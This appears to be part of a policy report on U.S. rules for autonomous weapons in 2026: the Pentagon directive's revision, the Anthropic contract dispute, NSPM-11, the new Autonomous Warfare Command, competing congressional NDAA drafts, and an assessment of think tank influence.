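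The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on autonomous weapons than their quarrel suggests. Anyone who wanted to put Claude in charge of a lethal weapon would have to show the Pentagon's own reviewers that it worked reliably under realistic conditions, and Amodei said nobody could do that yet. They disagreed over who gets to make that judgment. The Pentagon has good reason not to let a supplier veto a mission, but a manufacturer knows things about its product's failures that a buyer may not. The directive's review is also secret, so the public would have had to trust officials who were under orders to hurry.

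The two sides also used different terms. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", while the directive's category of autonomous weapons includes those that an operator supervises and can stop. Just Security cites the dispute as evidence that the term has no settled meaning. A contract that banned "fully autonomous weapons" without defining them might have left it unclear whether a drone swarm with one supervisor was allowed.

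### The order to update the directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which organizes policy on AI in national security under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for depending on single suppliers. He also required AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and agencies to test them rigorously.

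A one-sentence order in Trump's memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive, which the Pentagon must then review every year. The purposes were to keep up with AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities" and to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". Trump did not tell the Pentagon to tighten or loosen senior review, and the phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. No updated directive is public as of early December 2026.

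CSIS called the yearly review the first fixed revision cycle for the directive, though the 2012 text originally had to be renewed, reissued or canceled within five years. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy may be out of date six months after officials write it, which is the main argument for frequent revision. But a weapon can take years to develop, so its builders might pass the first senior review under one version of the rules and face another before fielding. Officials who found a safeguard inconvenient would also have a yearly chance to remove it.

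Trump's memorandum also defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The directive is stricter about operator-supervised weapons, which the operator must be able to stop before they do unacceptable damage. Correcting a weapon after it has hit the wrong target would satisfy the memorandum's wording but not the directive's. The memorandum's definition is loose because it has to cover every kind of national security AI, including software that only sorts documents. It would weaken the rules for weapons only if the Pentagon copied it into them.

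Other parts of NSPM-11 address disputes like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, without naming the company. Agencies must ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. This applies to subcontractors too. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, for example to keep a critical mission running, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

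This removes a source of restraint that neither think tanks nor Congress had created. For a while, a private contract limited autonomous weapons more strictly than the directive did. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause takes such limits out of contracts, and the memorandum threatens companies that insist on them. Anyone who wants a stricter limit now has to persuade the government to adopt it.

Trump also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, for "sensitive national security issues". Hegseth's January strategy had a classified annex as well. Campaigners and scholars can't criticize these annexes line by line, as they could the public 2012 and 2023 directives. Some outside review of testing may still be possible, since intelligence and Pentagon officials had until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI, which the government may publish "where appropriate".

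### What the repeal removed

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains that NSPM-11 repealed and replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024. Biden, too, had wanted the government to use more AI. The memorandum's full title, recorded in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, refers to both American leadership in AI and the technology's "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". Biden asked the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to check the most capable commercial models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

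A companion framework to Biden's memorandum barred agencies from certain uses of AI, such as taking people out of decisions about using nuclear weapons. It also barred them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested the system rigorously and had trained staff oversee the estimates. Trump repealed the memorandum and its "associated guidance," which appears to include this framework, and ordered officials to write a new governance policy within 90 days.

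The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review also contains the nuclear commitment, so repealing the framework did not by itself end it. Losing the casualty rule matters more, because it applied to software that only advises the people who fire weapons, which the directive's rules for autonomous weapons do not cover. The law still requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians before an attack, but it sets no testing standard for software that estimates that harm.

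Policy groups disagreed about the new memorandum. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, welcomed it in Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. In April the group had warned that supervision of autonomous weapons turns into "rubber-stamping" when operators have little time and trust the machine too much. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had sued the NSCAI over its closed meetings, was much more hostile. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) said the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations took a middle position in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, which ends with recommendations for Congress.

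### From $225 million to a new command

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator in 2025, started with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for roughly $54 billion, CSIS reported, about 240 times as much. Replicator had cost about $1 billion over two years. Congress may not approve the full amount, but even a tenth of it would buy far more autonomous systems than the Pentagon has ever bought. Even if only a few of them could choose their own targets, the senior review would have much more work than in its first decade, when no weapon went through it.

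Hegseth also reorganized procurement. According to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), on July 1 he created a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership. On April 29 he had told Congress that a "sub-unified command" (one beneath an existing command) for autonomous warfare was coming shortly, but by the autumn he wanted something larger.

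In a September 30 speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands are the four-star headquarters that direct forces from all the services, such as Indo-Pacific Command. They normally fight with what the services buy for them. Hegseth wanted this one to have "service-like authorities" and said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He also announced new career paths for troops who specialize in autonomy. Two weeks later, he said that each service would set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

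A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Hegseth named it after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army in heavy armor, and he compared their longbows to cheap drones that destroy expensive weapons. Work and Brimley had made the same argument about cost in 2014.

A one-page memo of November 30 from the project's leaders sets out the next steps. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists them:

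- By December 4, 2026, send instructions to the armed forces and direct the services to create career fields in robotics.
- By December 31, discuss with Congress the command's powers to buy equipment and act like a service.
- By January 7, 2027, send the president a nominee for commander.
- By October 1, 2027, have the command ready for its first operations.

Congress must authorize a new combatant command by law. But according to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could then give the command's leaders many of the same powers himself, though these would be less permanent than powers granted by statute.

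The directive binds combatant commands as well as services, so the new command would need the same approvals for an autonomous weapon. But the way it works would make the directive harder to apply. Hegseth wants operators and engineers to adapt weapons in fast cycles near the front, and the January strategy calls for feedback "within days not years". The three approving officials would have to decide repeatedly whether a change was "substantial" enough for a new review. The same command would also propose a weapon, buy it and use it in combat, which makes outside review more important. Its mission statement covers scale, adaptation and cost but not human judgment.

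### Is targeting software a weapon?

The most developed outside proposal for the update came from CSIS in July 2026. In *Defining Autonomy*, senior fellow Kateryna Bondar and research assistant Matt Mande argued that more and more of the important decisions, such as which target to attack and with which drone, are made in the software that connects drones and missiles. They argued that the Pentagon was instead looking for autonomy in the individual drone or missile.

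They based this mainly on Ukraine, which uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types. Drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war. Ukrainian forces manage theirs with a program called Delta, which volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines video, satellite images and reports from civilians, and keeps drones from colliding or attacking friendly troops. A single small attack drone still needs three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander, but Bondar and Mande expect software to take over much of their work.

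The nearest U.S. equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the video-analysis project that Work started in 2017. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Bondar and Mande think it is better suited to intelligence and targeting than to directing thousands of drones, and they criticize the services for each building a separate system alongside it.

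They proposed redefining an autonomous weapon system as "any agent", whether inside a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They also wanted the government to own this software, so that no company's chief executive could withdraw it, and the military to start experimenting with autonomy in its exercises immediately.

The new definition would not change how some systems are classified. Suppose a commander authorizes a program to attack enemy vehicles in a valley for an hour, and the program finds the vehicles and assigns a drone to each. Under the 2023 directive, the drones and the program together are already an autonomous weapon system that needs senior review, because no person selected the vehicles. For the same reason, a manager's argument that each drone is only semi-autonomous, since it flies only to its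 assigned vehicle, would fail.

The new definition would still help, because reviewers could examine the program itself and not only the drones it currently commands. It would also prevent a service from treating the software as ordinary office equipment. But it would not cover a program that recommends targets for a person to approve, since a person still intervenes. U.S. forces appear to use AI this way now. NOTUS cited reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people were presumably approving strikes at once, but the pace left little time to question each target. In the same period, U.S. forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that was labeled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data.

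Bondar and Mande wrote in the next sentence that "any agent" whose actions can lead to a kill would come under the directive. This is much broader than their definition and would cover programs that recommend targets. It might also cover the database that contained the old label for the school. Senior officials could not review every such system twice. The Pentagon would need something in between, which CSIS did not spell out, such as testing rules for all targeting software and senior approval only for software that can attack by itself.

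Some of their evidence is also inconsistent. They wrote that nobody has fielded a drone that handles a whole attack by itself, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Later they wrote that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". Just Security describes the V2U as reportedly able to select and attack targets without an operator. Whether the V2U can do this is important because they argue that the United States should not wait when Russia is already fielding such systems.

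The article in Just Security, published that same month, made the more modest proposal that the Pentagon keep the definitions and explain how they apply to current weapons and to "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for systems in which AI agents plan and carry out several steps of an operation. It also warned that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so companies will define such terms if officials do not.

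### Who has the Pentagon's ear

The directive gives particular officials power over autonomous weapons, so their backgrounds matter. Deputy Secretary Feinberg, who can waive the senior review in an urgent case, co-founded the investment firm Cerberus. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is a former Uber executive. He approves autonomous weapons before development, runs the board that removes barriers, and is responsible under the directive for minimum standards of reliability.

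The new command has similar leaders, who know combat and business well and have not made careers of writing policy. Owen West, the chief executive of Project Agincourt, is a Marine veteran who traded energy at Goldman Sachs and then led the Defense Innovation Unit. Max Strasiser, the chief operating officer, is a Navy SEAL senior chief who developed unmanned systems for his unit. Both report directly to Hegseth.

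Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, which will study the future of warfare and the technology the military needs. Michael is setting it up, and its co-directors are Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich, the former Republican House speaker. Luckey co-founded Anduril, which sold the Pentagon drones under Replicator, and Musk's company makes Grok. Luckey and Musk will therefore advise the military on what to buy in markets where their own companies sell. The NSCAI had the same conflict of interest, but it eventually had to meet in public. Whether Project Meridian has to do so depends on how the Pentagon sets it up.

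NSPM-11 also gave officials 120 days to begin setting up a "strategic reserve" of AI experts from outside the government who would help with national security problems when needed. Think tank researchers could join, but AI companies employ most of the people with the technical skills.

The main exception to this pattern is Elbridge Colby, who became under secretary for policy in April 2025. He had directed the defense program at CNAS after his first period at the Pentagon. His post matters more for the directive than any other because the Department of Defense lists the policy office as responsible for it. Under the 2023 arrangements, his staff would draft the update, and he would be one of the approving officials for every autonomous weapon that needs review. Colby's best-known work is about deterring China, not autonomy, so it is hard to infer from his time at CNAS what he would want in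 the directive.

### 2014, 2022 and 2026

Think tanks have had three clear chances to influence policy on autonomy in weapons, and in 2026 they had less access to the people working on that policy than they did the other two times.

| | 2014 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the change | Hagel and Work | Pentagon officials, who faced a ten-year deadline | The president |
| Who led it | Work, who had just run CNAS | Horowitz, a professor who had written for CNAS | Hegseth; the drafters of the update are not public |
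| Main think tank papers | *20YY*, Scharre's papers on swarms, CSBA's offset paper | Allen's paper for CSIS | Bondar and Mande's paper for CSIS |
| Time available | No fixed limit | About eight months from announcement to release | 90 days |
| Overlap with official policy | Work's building blocks resembled *20YY* | The new text at least partly met Allen's requests | No public text to compare |

In 2022 Horowitz said publicly what he intended to fix, so Allen could focus his advice on questions that were still open. After the release, an official also answered campaigners' questions about specific wording.

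In 2026, Bondar and Mande could argue about what an update should contain, but they had only the president's one sentence to work from, with no draft and no official publicly explaining the Pentagon's thinking. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what the Pentagon was considering and told NOTUS the following week that he had not heard back.

Some of their advice also followed decisions the administration had already made. They recommended housing the new software in the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group after Hegseth had told Congress that a command was coming. They called for government ownership a month after Trump had told agencies not to let companies disable military AI. Their proposal on definitions, however, would put more software under the directive at a time when Hegseth wanted fewer requirements. If the Pentagon adopts it, that will be better evidence of a think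 tank's influence than another endorsement of drones.

Outsiders have had even less success correcting misunderstandings. Allen, writing for CSIS in 2022, and Horowitz in 2025 both explained that the directive does not require a human in the loop. But in June 2026 the department official who spoke to NOTUS, trying to reassure critics, said the directive maintained that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is not true of a Phalanx in automatic mode, which can fire without an operator approving each target.

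Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops, but weaker reasons to find out how often a weapon hits civilians, and they were under orders to hurry. Perhaps for that reason, Horowitz looked to Congress rather than another Pentagon revision to protect the human role. He said Congress could make a difference by writing into law that people decide on the use of force.

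## Who can hold the Pentagon to its own rules?

Pentagon leaders can rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons whenever they want, and the Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth created in January 2026 can waive any requirement that is not law. If they loosened the rules, the main outside check would be Congress, which so far has mostly required reports. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing many of the directive's safeguards into law. Inside the Pentagon, weapons testers, lawyers and specialists in civilian harm can also find problems before a weapon reaches troops, but Hegseth has weakened some of their offices.

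### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress added one reporting duty in each of the last three defense acts. The Congressional Research Service lists them, and *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes them in detail.

| Defense act | What the Pentagon must report | When | What Congress may still not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days of the change | What officials are considering before they decide |
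| Fiscal 2025 | Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including weapons that received a waiver | Every year through 2029 | Which weapons officials rejected, and which ones engineers redesigned to avoid review |
| Fiscal 2026 | Any waiver, with the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver | Whether the waiver lasted longer than expected |

The Pentagon's yearly reports and waiver notices go to the defense committees, not to the public. The waiver notices must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. Officials have refused to say publicly whether any weapon has passed senior review, but if the Pentagon has filed its yearly reports, committee members probably know.

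None of these duties gives Congress the power to stop a weapon or a rule change, and they apply only when the Pentagon acts. The 90-day deadline that the president set in NSPM-11 for a new directive passed in September, but missing it did not change the existing directive, so the Pentagon did not have to explain the delay to the committees.

Basumallik and colleagues recommend that the waiver rule require a new notice whenever the Pentagon extends a waiver, and regular updates on any waiver without an end date. Otherwise, an "urgent" exception could last for years after a single notice.

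Other parts of the fiscal 2026 act show how slowly a reporting requirement can work. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, and the committee must report by January 31, 2027, on the risks of advanced AI and on ways to keep people making the appropriate decisions. Its co-chairs are the deputy secretary, who can waive senior review, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who has to approve autonomous weapons. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues could not tell from public records whether the committee existed, and Congress had not required the Pentagon to announce it.

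The same act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but not until January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A targeting program for a small special operations team could therefore go unassessed, even though it might matter far more than an office chatbot with thousands of users.

On nuclear weapons, Congress has stated a policy but has not passed a ban. The fiscal 2025 defense authorization act declares that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration has no penalty. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review is more explicit about keeping a human in the loop, but any administration can replace it.

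### What the Senate committee would write into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee drafted its version of the fiscal 2027 defense act within days of NSPM-11. The committee approved it 18 to 9, The Washington Times (2026) reported. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), this was the committee's first attempt to regulate the subject.

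Arms Control Today reports that the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the committee also wanted the law to require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase that Scharre's working group had put into the 2012 directive.

Neither phrase is precise. The draft gives them more content through a list of things that a system must do:

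- let human operators supervise it;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give its controllers enough data to monitor it;
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee describes the draft as writing the existing review process into law. That would protect the process from the Barrier Removal Board, which cannot waive laws. Officials could still revise the directive, for example after one of the yearly reviews that NSPM-11 requires, but they could not weaken it below the minimum set by the law.

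The draft would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", wording taken almost directly from the directive. It would also create a central repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could be one of the draft's most useful parts, because identical weapons share the same flaws and a near miss in one unit may be the only warning about the rest.

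The draft would bar the Pentagon from using AI or autonomous technology for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", for applying lethal force without appropriate human judgment, or for monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States. The last two uses resemble those that Anthropic had refused to allow. But Anthropic ruled out fully autonomous weapons, while the committee would allow them if the human judgment involved was "appropriate".

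The nuclear ban is clearer but narrow. It would not prevent the military from using AI to detect an incoming attack, choose nuclear targets or recommend a response. A president could make the final decision but base it on a false warning from an AI system.

### A radar-hunting drone under the Senate draft

The Senate list could be stricter than the directive for weapons that work without supervision. The drone described earlier circles for three hours and attacks any radar that matches its library. While its radio link works, an operator can watch it and call it off, so it probably meets the first four requirements.

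An enemy would try to jam that link, and without it nobody can supervise the drone or take manual control. The Army could design the drone to fly home whenever it loses contact, which would probably satisfy the draft, but then the enemy could protect its radars by jamming the link. Under the 2023 directive, the Army can instead ask senior officials to approve a drone that keeps hunting. It isn't clear whether the Senate draft would still allow this. Pentagon lawyers could argue that a drone "allows for" supervision if an operator can supervise it when the link works. Campaigners would probably answer that a safeguard has to work in combat, where jamming is normal.

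This drone could easily meet the record-keeping rule if it uses a fixed library of signals. The Army could keep a copy of the library and have the drone transmit each match before it dives. The rule would be harder to meet for a drone that recognizes trucks with a neural network. The drone could send the image and its confidence score, but engineers often cannot explain why a network classified an image as it did. It is unclear whether the score would count as the weapon's "logic", and the answer would determine how much investigators could learn after a mistake.

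### The bills behind the draft

Several members of Congress, most of them Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in early June. According to Arms Control Today, the committee's text mostly follows a bill that Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on June 8. Reed is the senior Democrat on the committee, and Coons on the subcommittee that writes the Pentagon's budget. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text into its own draft.

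The draft also includes large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* in the Senate on June 4. Its title contains the phrase the committee adopted, and the bill uses the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report that Kelly got the provision added to the defense bill.

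Senator Adam Schiff separately proposed the *HALO Act* (2026), which would set safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", and require accountable individuals for each system. Including semi-autonomous weapons matters because the directive exempts them from senior review, even when an operator has only seconds to approve a target the software suggested.

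Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would have banned the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. The committee left this out, and its ban on AI launch decisions is closer to a bipartisan proposal from 2023. Its protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in the other Democratic bills.

The draft does not mention the waiver that lets the deputy secretary skip senior review in urgent cases, which Basumallik and colleagues think leaves the waiver's future unclear. If the review becomes law and the waiver does not, the deputy secretary might lose the power to skip the review, and the Pentagon could reasonably object to that in a war. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write a waiver into the law and have the whole provision expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit the rules. But if Congress could not agree on a replacement,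 the safeguards would lapse. Human Rights Watch had the same fear about the expiry date in the 2012 directive.

### What the House wants

The House Armed Services Committee preferred to let the Pentagon write the rules. Its version of the act would give the department a year after enactment to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including the directive. The update would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorize, supervise and end a use of force.

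That is more specific than the president's one-sentence order, but it sets fewer minimum standards than the Senate draft. It does address who is responsible, a question campaigners have raised since 2012. If investigators knew in advance who was named as responsible for an attack, it would be harder to blame the software afterward.

The House committee was more explicit about software that only gives advice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a provision requiring new or revised guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about using force. The provision covers planning, finding targets, and matching weapons to targets. CSIS wanted the directive to take this kind of software into account, and U.S. forces probably used it in Iran. However, the committee would let the Pentagon decide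 what the guidelines require.

Both chambers also want to create a combatant command for autonomous systems, as Hegseth does. A Senate committee staffer told Breaking Defense that the new command would receive "some test and evaluation authorities" (*SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026). Testing by the people who will use a weapon can be faster and more realistic. But if the command also buys the weapon, it will have an interest in the result, which makes independent testers more important.

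### Where the bill stands

The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The Senate has not passed one. On July 14, a motion to begin debate on the committee's draft received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, wrote in September that negotiators might simply work from the committee's draft and the House bill.

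The bill was still pending on November 17, when Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to leave out provisions that he thought would harm the AI chip industry. No compromise text appears to be public as of early December. Last year's act became law on December 18, the 65th year in a row that Congress had passed one, as Wilson (2025) notes in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A compromise this month is therefore quite possible, but unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins in January.

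The rules on autonomous weapons could still change or disappear in the negotiations. The House and Senate texts could be combined fairly easily. Congress could set the Senate's minimum standards and give the Pentagon a year, as the House text does, to put them into the directive. If negotiators choose only the House approach, Hegseth's officials will write the standards that are supposed to bind them.

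A law would also need enforcement. Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) describes both bills as partly an effort to check the Pentagon, and notes that the Senate's draft restricts officials' travel until they meet certain requirements. Two of the draft's sections limit travel money for the office of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Neither is in the part on autonomy, but Congress could use the same method if the Pentagon failed to report a waiver.

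### Who supported new rules

Horowitz supported the general idea of putting the human role into law, though he did not endorse the whole Senate draft in his remarks to NOTUS. In Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the draft's incident repository, privacy assessments, and requirements to review and verify AI models.

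On October 22, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), which also urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act. The Senate committee had finished its draft four months earlier, so the paper could influence only the negotiations.

In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, civilian protection specialists Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) acknowledged that senators were taking steps to restrict military AI but thought important gaps remained.

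### Six questions from Senator Gallego

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, tried to get answers without waiting for a law. On June 12, a week after the president ordered the update, he wrote to Hegseth about the risks of revising the directive in 90 days. The letter, which the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) published, asked for answers by June 26 to six questions:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including from software that recommends targets?
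2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether enemies might use accidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its bases or overflight rights in allied countries?
3. How will it balance speed against the risk that an enemy manipulates a weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians?
4. What protects civilians in the countries that host U.S. forces?
5. Do allies know when the United States brings autonomous weapons into or through their territory, and how often do they get briefings?
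6. Which civilian-harm staff work on these weapons, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have any of its own?

The second and third questions concern a risk that gets little attention in the debate about human control. An enemy could counter an autonomous weapon by tricking it into hitting a village in a country that hosts U.S. troops. One such accident might persuade the host government to close a base. Gallego was therefore making a military argument for safeguards, which might appeal to colleagues who care less about the moral one.

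He had not heard back by the following week, and it is unclear whether he ever did. The Pentagon has no legal obligation to answer a letter from a single senator, but it is legally required to carry out its duties under the defense acts.

### The testers

Laws and directives depend on people who can tell whether a weapon meets them. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that the people who judge a weapon would not work for the people who buy it. After engineers show that a missile can hit its target on a test range, operational testers check whether ordinary troops can make it work in realistic combat conditions, against an opponent who is trying to defeat it.

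In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He estimated this would save more than $300 million a year. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. But the Senate committee would give the office more work on autonomous weapons.

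Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere, did tasks the law did not require, and slowed weapons deliveries to troops. The military services do run their own tests, and a rival that fields a decent drone this year may be more dangerous than one that takes five years to field a perfect one. The Senate committee shares some of this impatience. Its draft includes a section on an alternative testing route for certain programs.

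But the evidence from Replicator only partly supports his argument. In the Harvard study, the obstacle to testing was limited facilities, which a smaller staff would not expand. And if drones repeatedly failed their tests, as The Wall Street Journal reported, fielding them sooner would have meant that they failed at the front instead.

The cuts matter more for autonomous weapons than for most others because the looser retesting rules of 2023 rely on the director's judgment. That made sense when the director had a full staff to examine each update.

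### Civilian-harm staff and lawyers

The Pentagon set up a program on civilian harm in 2022, after a U.S. drone strike in Kabul the previous year killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The program was supposed to put specialists in military headquarters, where they would help commanders understand who lived near a target and investigate strikes that went wrong. Congress also passed a law requiring a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

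In March 2025, news organizations reported that the Pentagon was planning to close both the center and the policy office that ran the program. Hegseth has argued that overly restrictive rules hold troops back. Because the center exists by statute, he can leave it with few people but cannot abolish it without Congress. The Pentagon's instruction on civilian harm was apparently still in force in June 2026, since the Senate committee's draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), calls for a report on progress in carrying it out. It is unclear how many specialists remain to do that work, which is partly what Gallego wanted to know.

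Losing these specialists weakens a check that the directive relies on. Senior officials must confirm that an autonomous weapon's design accounts for risks to people who are not targets. Testers can measure how often a drone mistakes a bus for a truck, but to estimate the risk to passengers they also need someone who knows how many buses use the road.

Military lawyers also review every new weapon. They ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a military target instead of hitting soldiers and civilians alike. The review does not decide whether a particular attack is lawful, which depends on where and when a commander uses the weapon. But the lawfulness of an autonomous weapon is hard to separate from the lawfulness of its attacks. A radar-hunting drone may be lawful over an empty desert and unlawful near a busy airport, so the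 lawyers' approval may have to include limits on where troops can use it.

The legal review depends largely on Pentagon rules. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires such reviews, but the United States never ratified it. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks. Their successors have the same formal duties, but after the firings they may be slower to object to a weapon the secretary wants quickly.

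## How much did think tanks cause, and did their funders steer them?

Think tanks cannot sign a directive or cut the Pentagon's budget, so researchers have to infer their influence on U.S. policy from dates, texts and the memories of people who usually have a stake in the answer.

Think tanks claim to have plenty of influence. The political scientist Donald Abelson examined such claims in *Do Think Tanks Matter?* and found that think tanks have less influence than their visibility in the news suggests, according to the University of Western Ontario, where he taught. A review in the Canadian Book Review Annual noted his warning that people's opinion of a think tank depends on their own politics.

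Statistics can help measure think tanks' influence when researchers have many governments to compare. *Think Tanks*, a study from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, compared U.S. states over time. It found that free-market institutes had moved several of eight economic policies in the direction they wanted, but that lobby groups had a far larger effect. Researchers can't make that comparison for the directive, because it is the policy of a single department.

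### Four questions to ask of each policy

For single cases, political scientists use a method called process tracing. They spell out each step in a causal story, work out what evidence that step should have left behind, and look for it. Four questions cover most of what matters here:

- **Did the idea come first?** A paper that appeared after the decision cannot have caused it. But a paper that appeared earlier may have had no effect, since many similar ideas are usually in circulation.
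- **Does its wording reappear?** An unusual phrase, or a copied mistake, is strong evidence. A common phrase is weak evidence, and a missing one means little, because officials rewrite what they borrow.
- **Did its author hold the pen?** If so, the author almost certainly had influence, but the institute that once employed the author may have had none.
- **Would the policy have moved anyway?** This is the hardest question, because it requires weighing every other cause.

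A similarity between a think tank paper and a policy is stronger evidence of borrowing when it is less likely to have arisen by chance. The 2023 directive, for example, has a flowchart that resembles the one in Gregory Allen's CSIS paper. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the drafters borrowed from Allen, and that drafters would include a flowchart 80 percent of the time if they borrowed and 40 percent of the time if they did not. With these invented numbers, the flowchart raises the probability of borrowing only to about 67 percent. No phrase coined by Allen has turned up in the directive, but if one had, and the chance of its appearing without borrowing were 2 percent instead of 40, the probability would rise to about 98 percent.

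### What the four cases show

| Policy | Did the idea come first? | Does the wording reappear? | Who held the pen? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 directive | Only general writing, such as Singer's book on military robots | CNAS later used the Pentagon's words | Scharre, as an official | Probably |
| Third Offset | Yes for CNAS's *20YY*, no for CSBA's paper | Broad themes, no distinctive phrases | Work, who had just run CNAS | A turn toward China, probably; the focus on autonomy is less certain |
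| 2023 revision | Officials announced the revision before Allen's paper | A similar flowchart, and answers to some of his questions | Horowitz, a professor who had written for CNAS | A reissue, yes; these particular changes, perhaps not |
| NSPM-11 | No for CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* | Nothing distinctive | Not public | Probably |

The 2012 directive is the weakest case for think tank influence, because the ideas and wording went from the Pentagon to CNAS. Records showing that outsiders briefed the drafters could change this conclusion, but none appear to be public.

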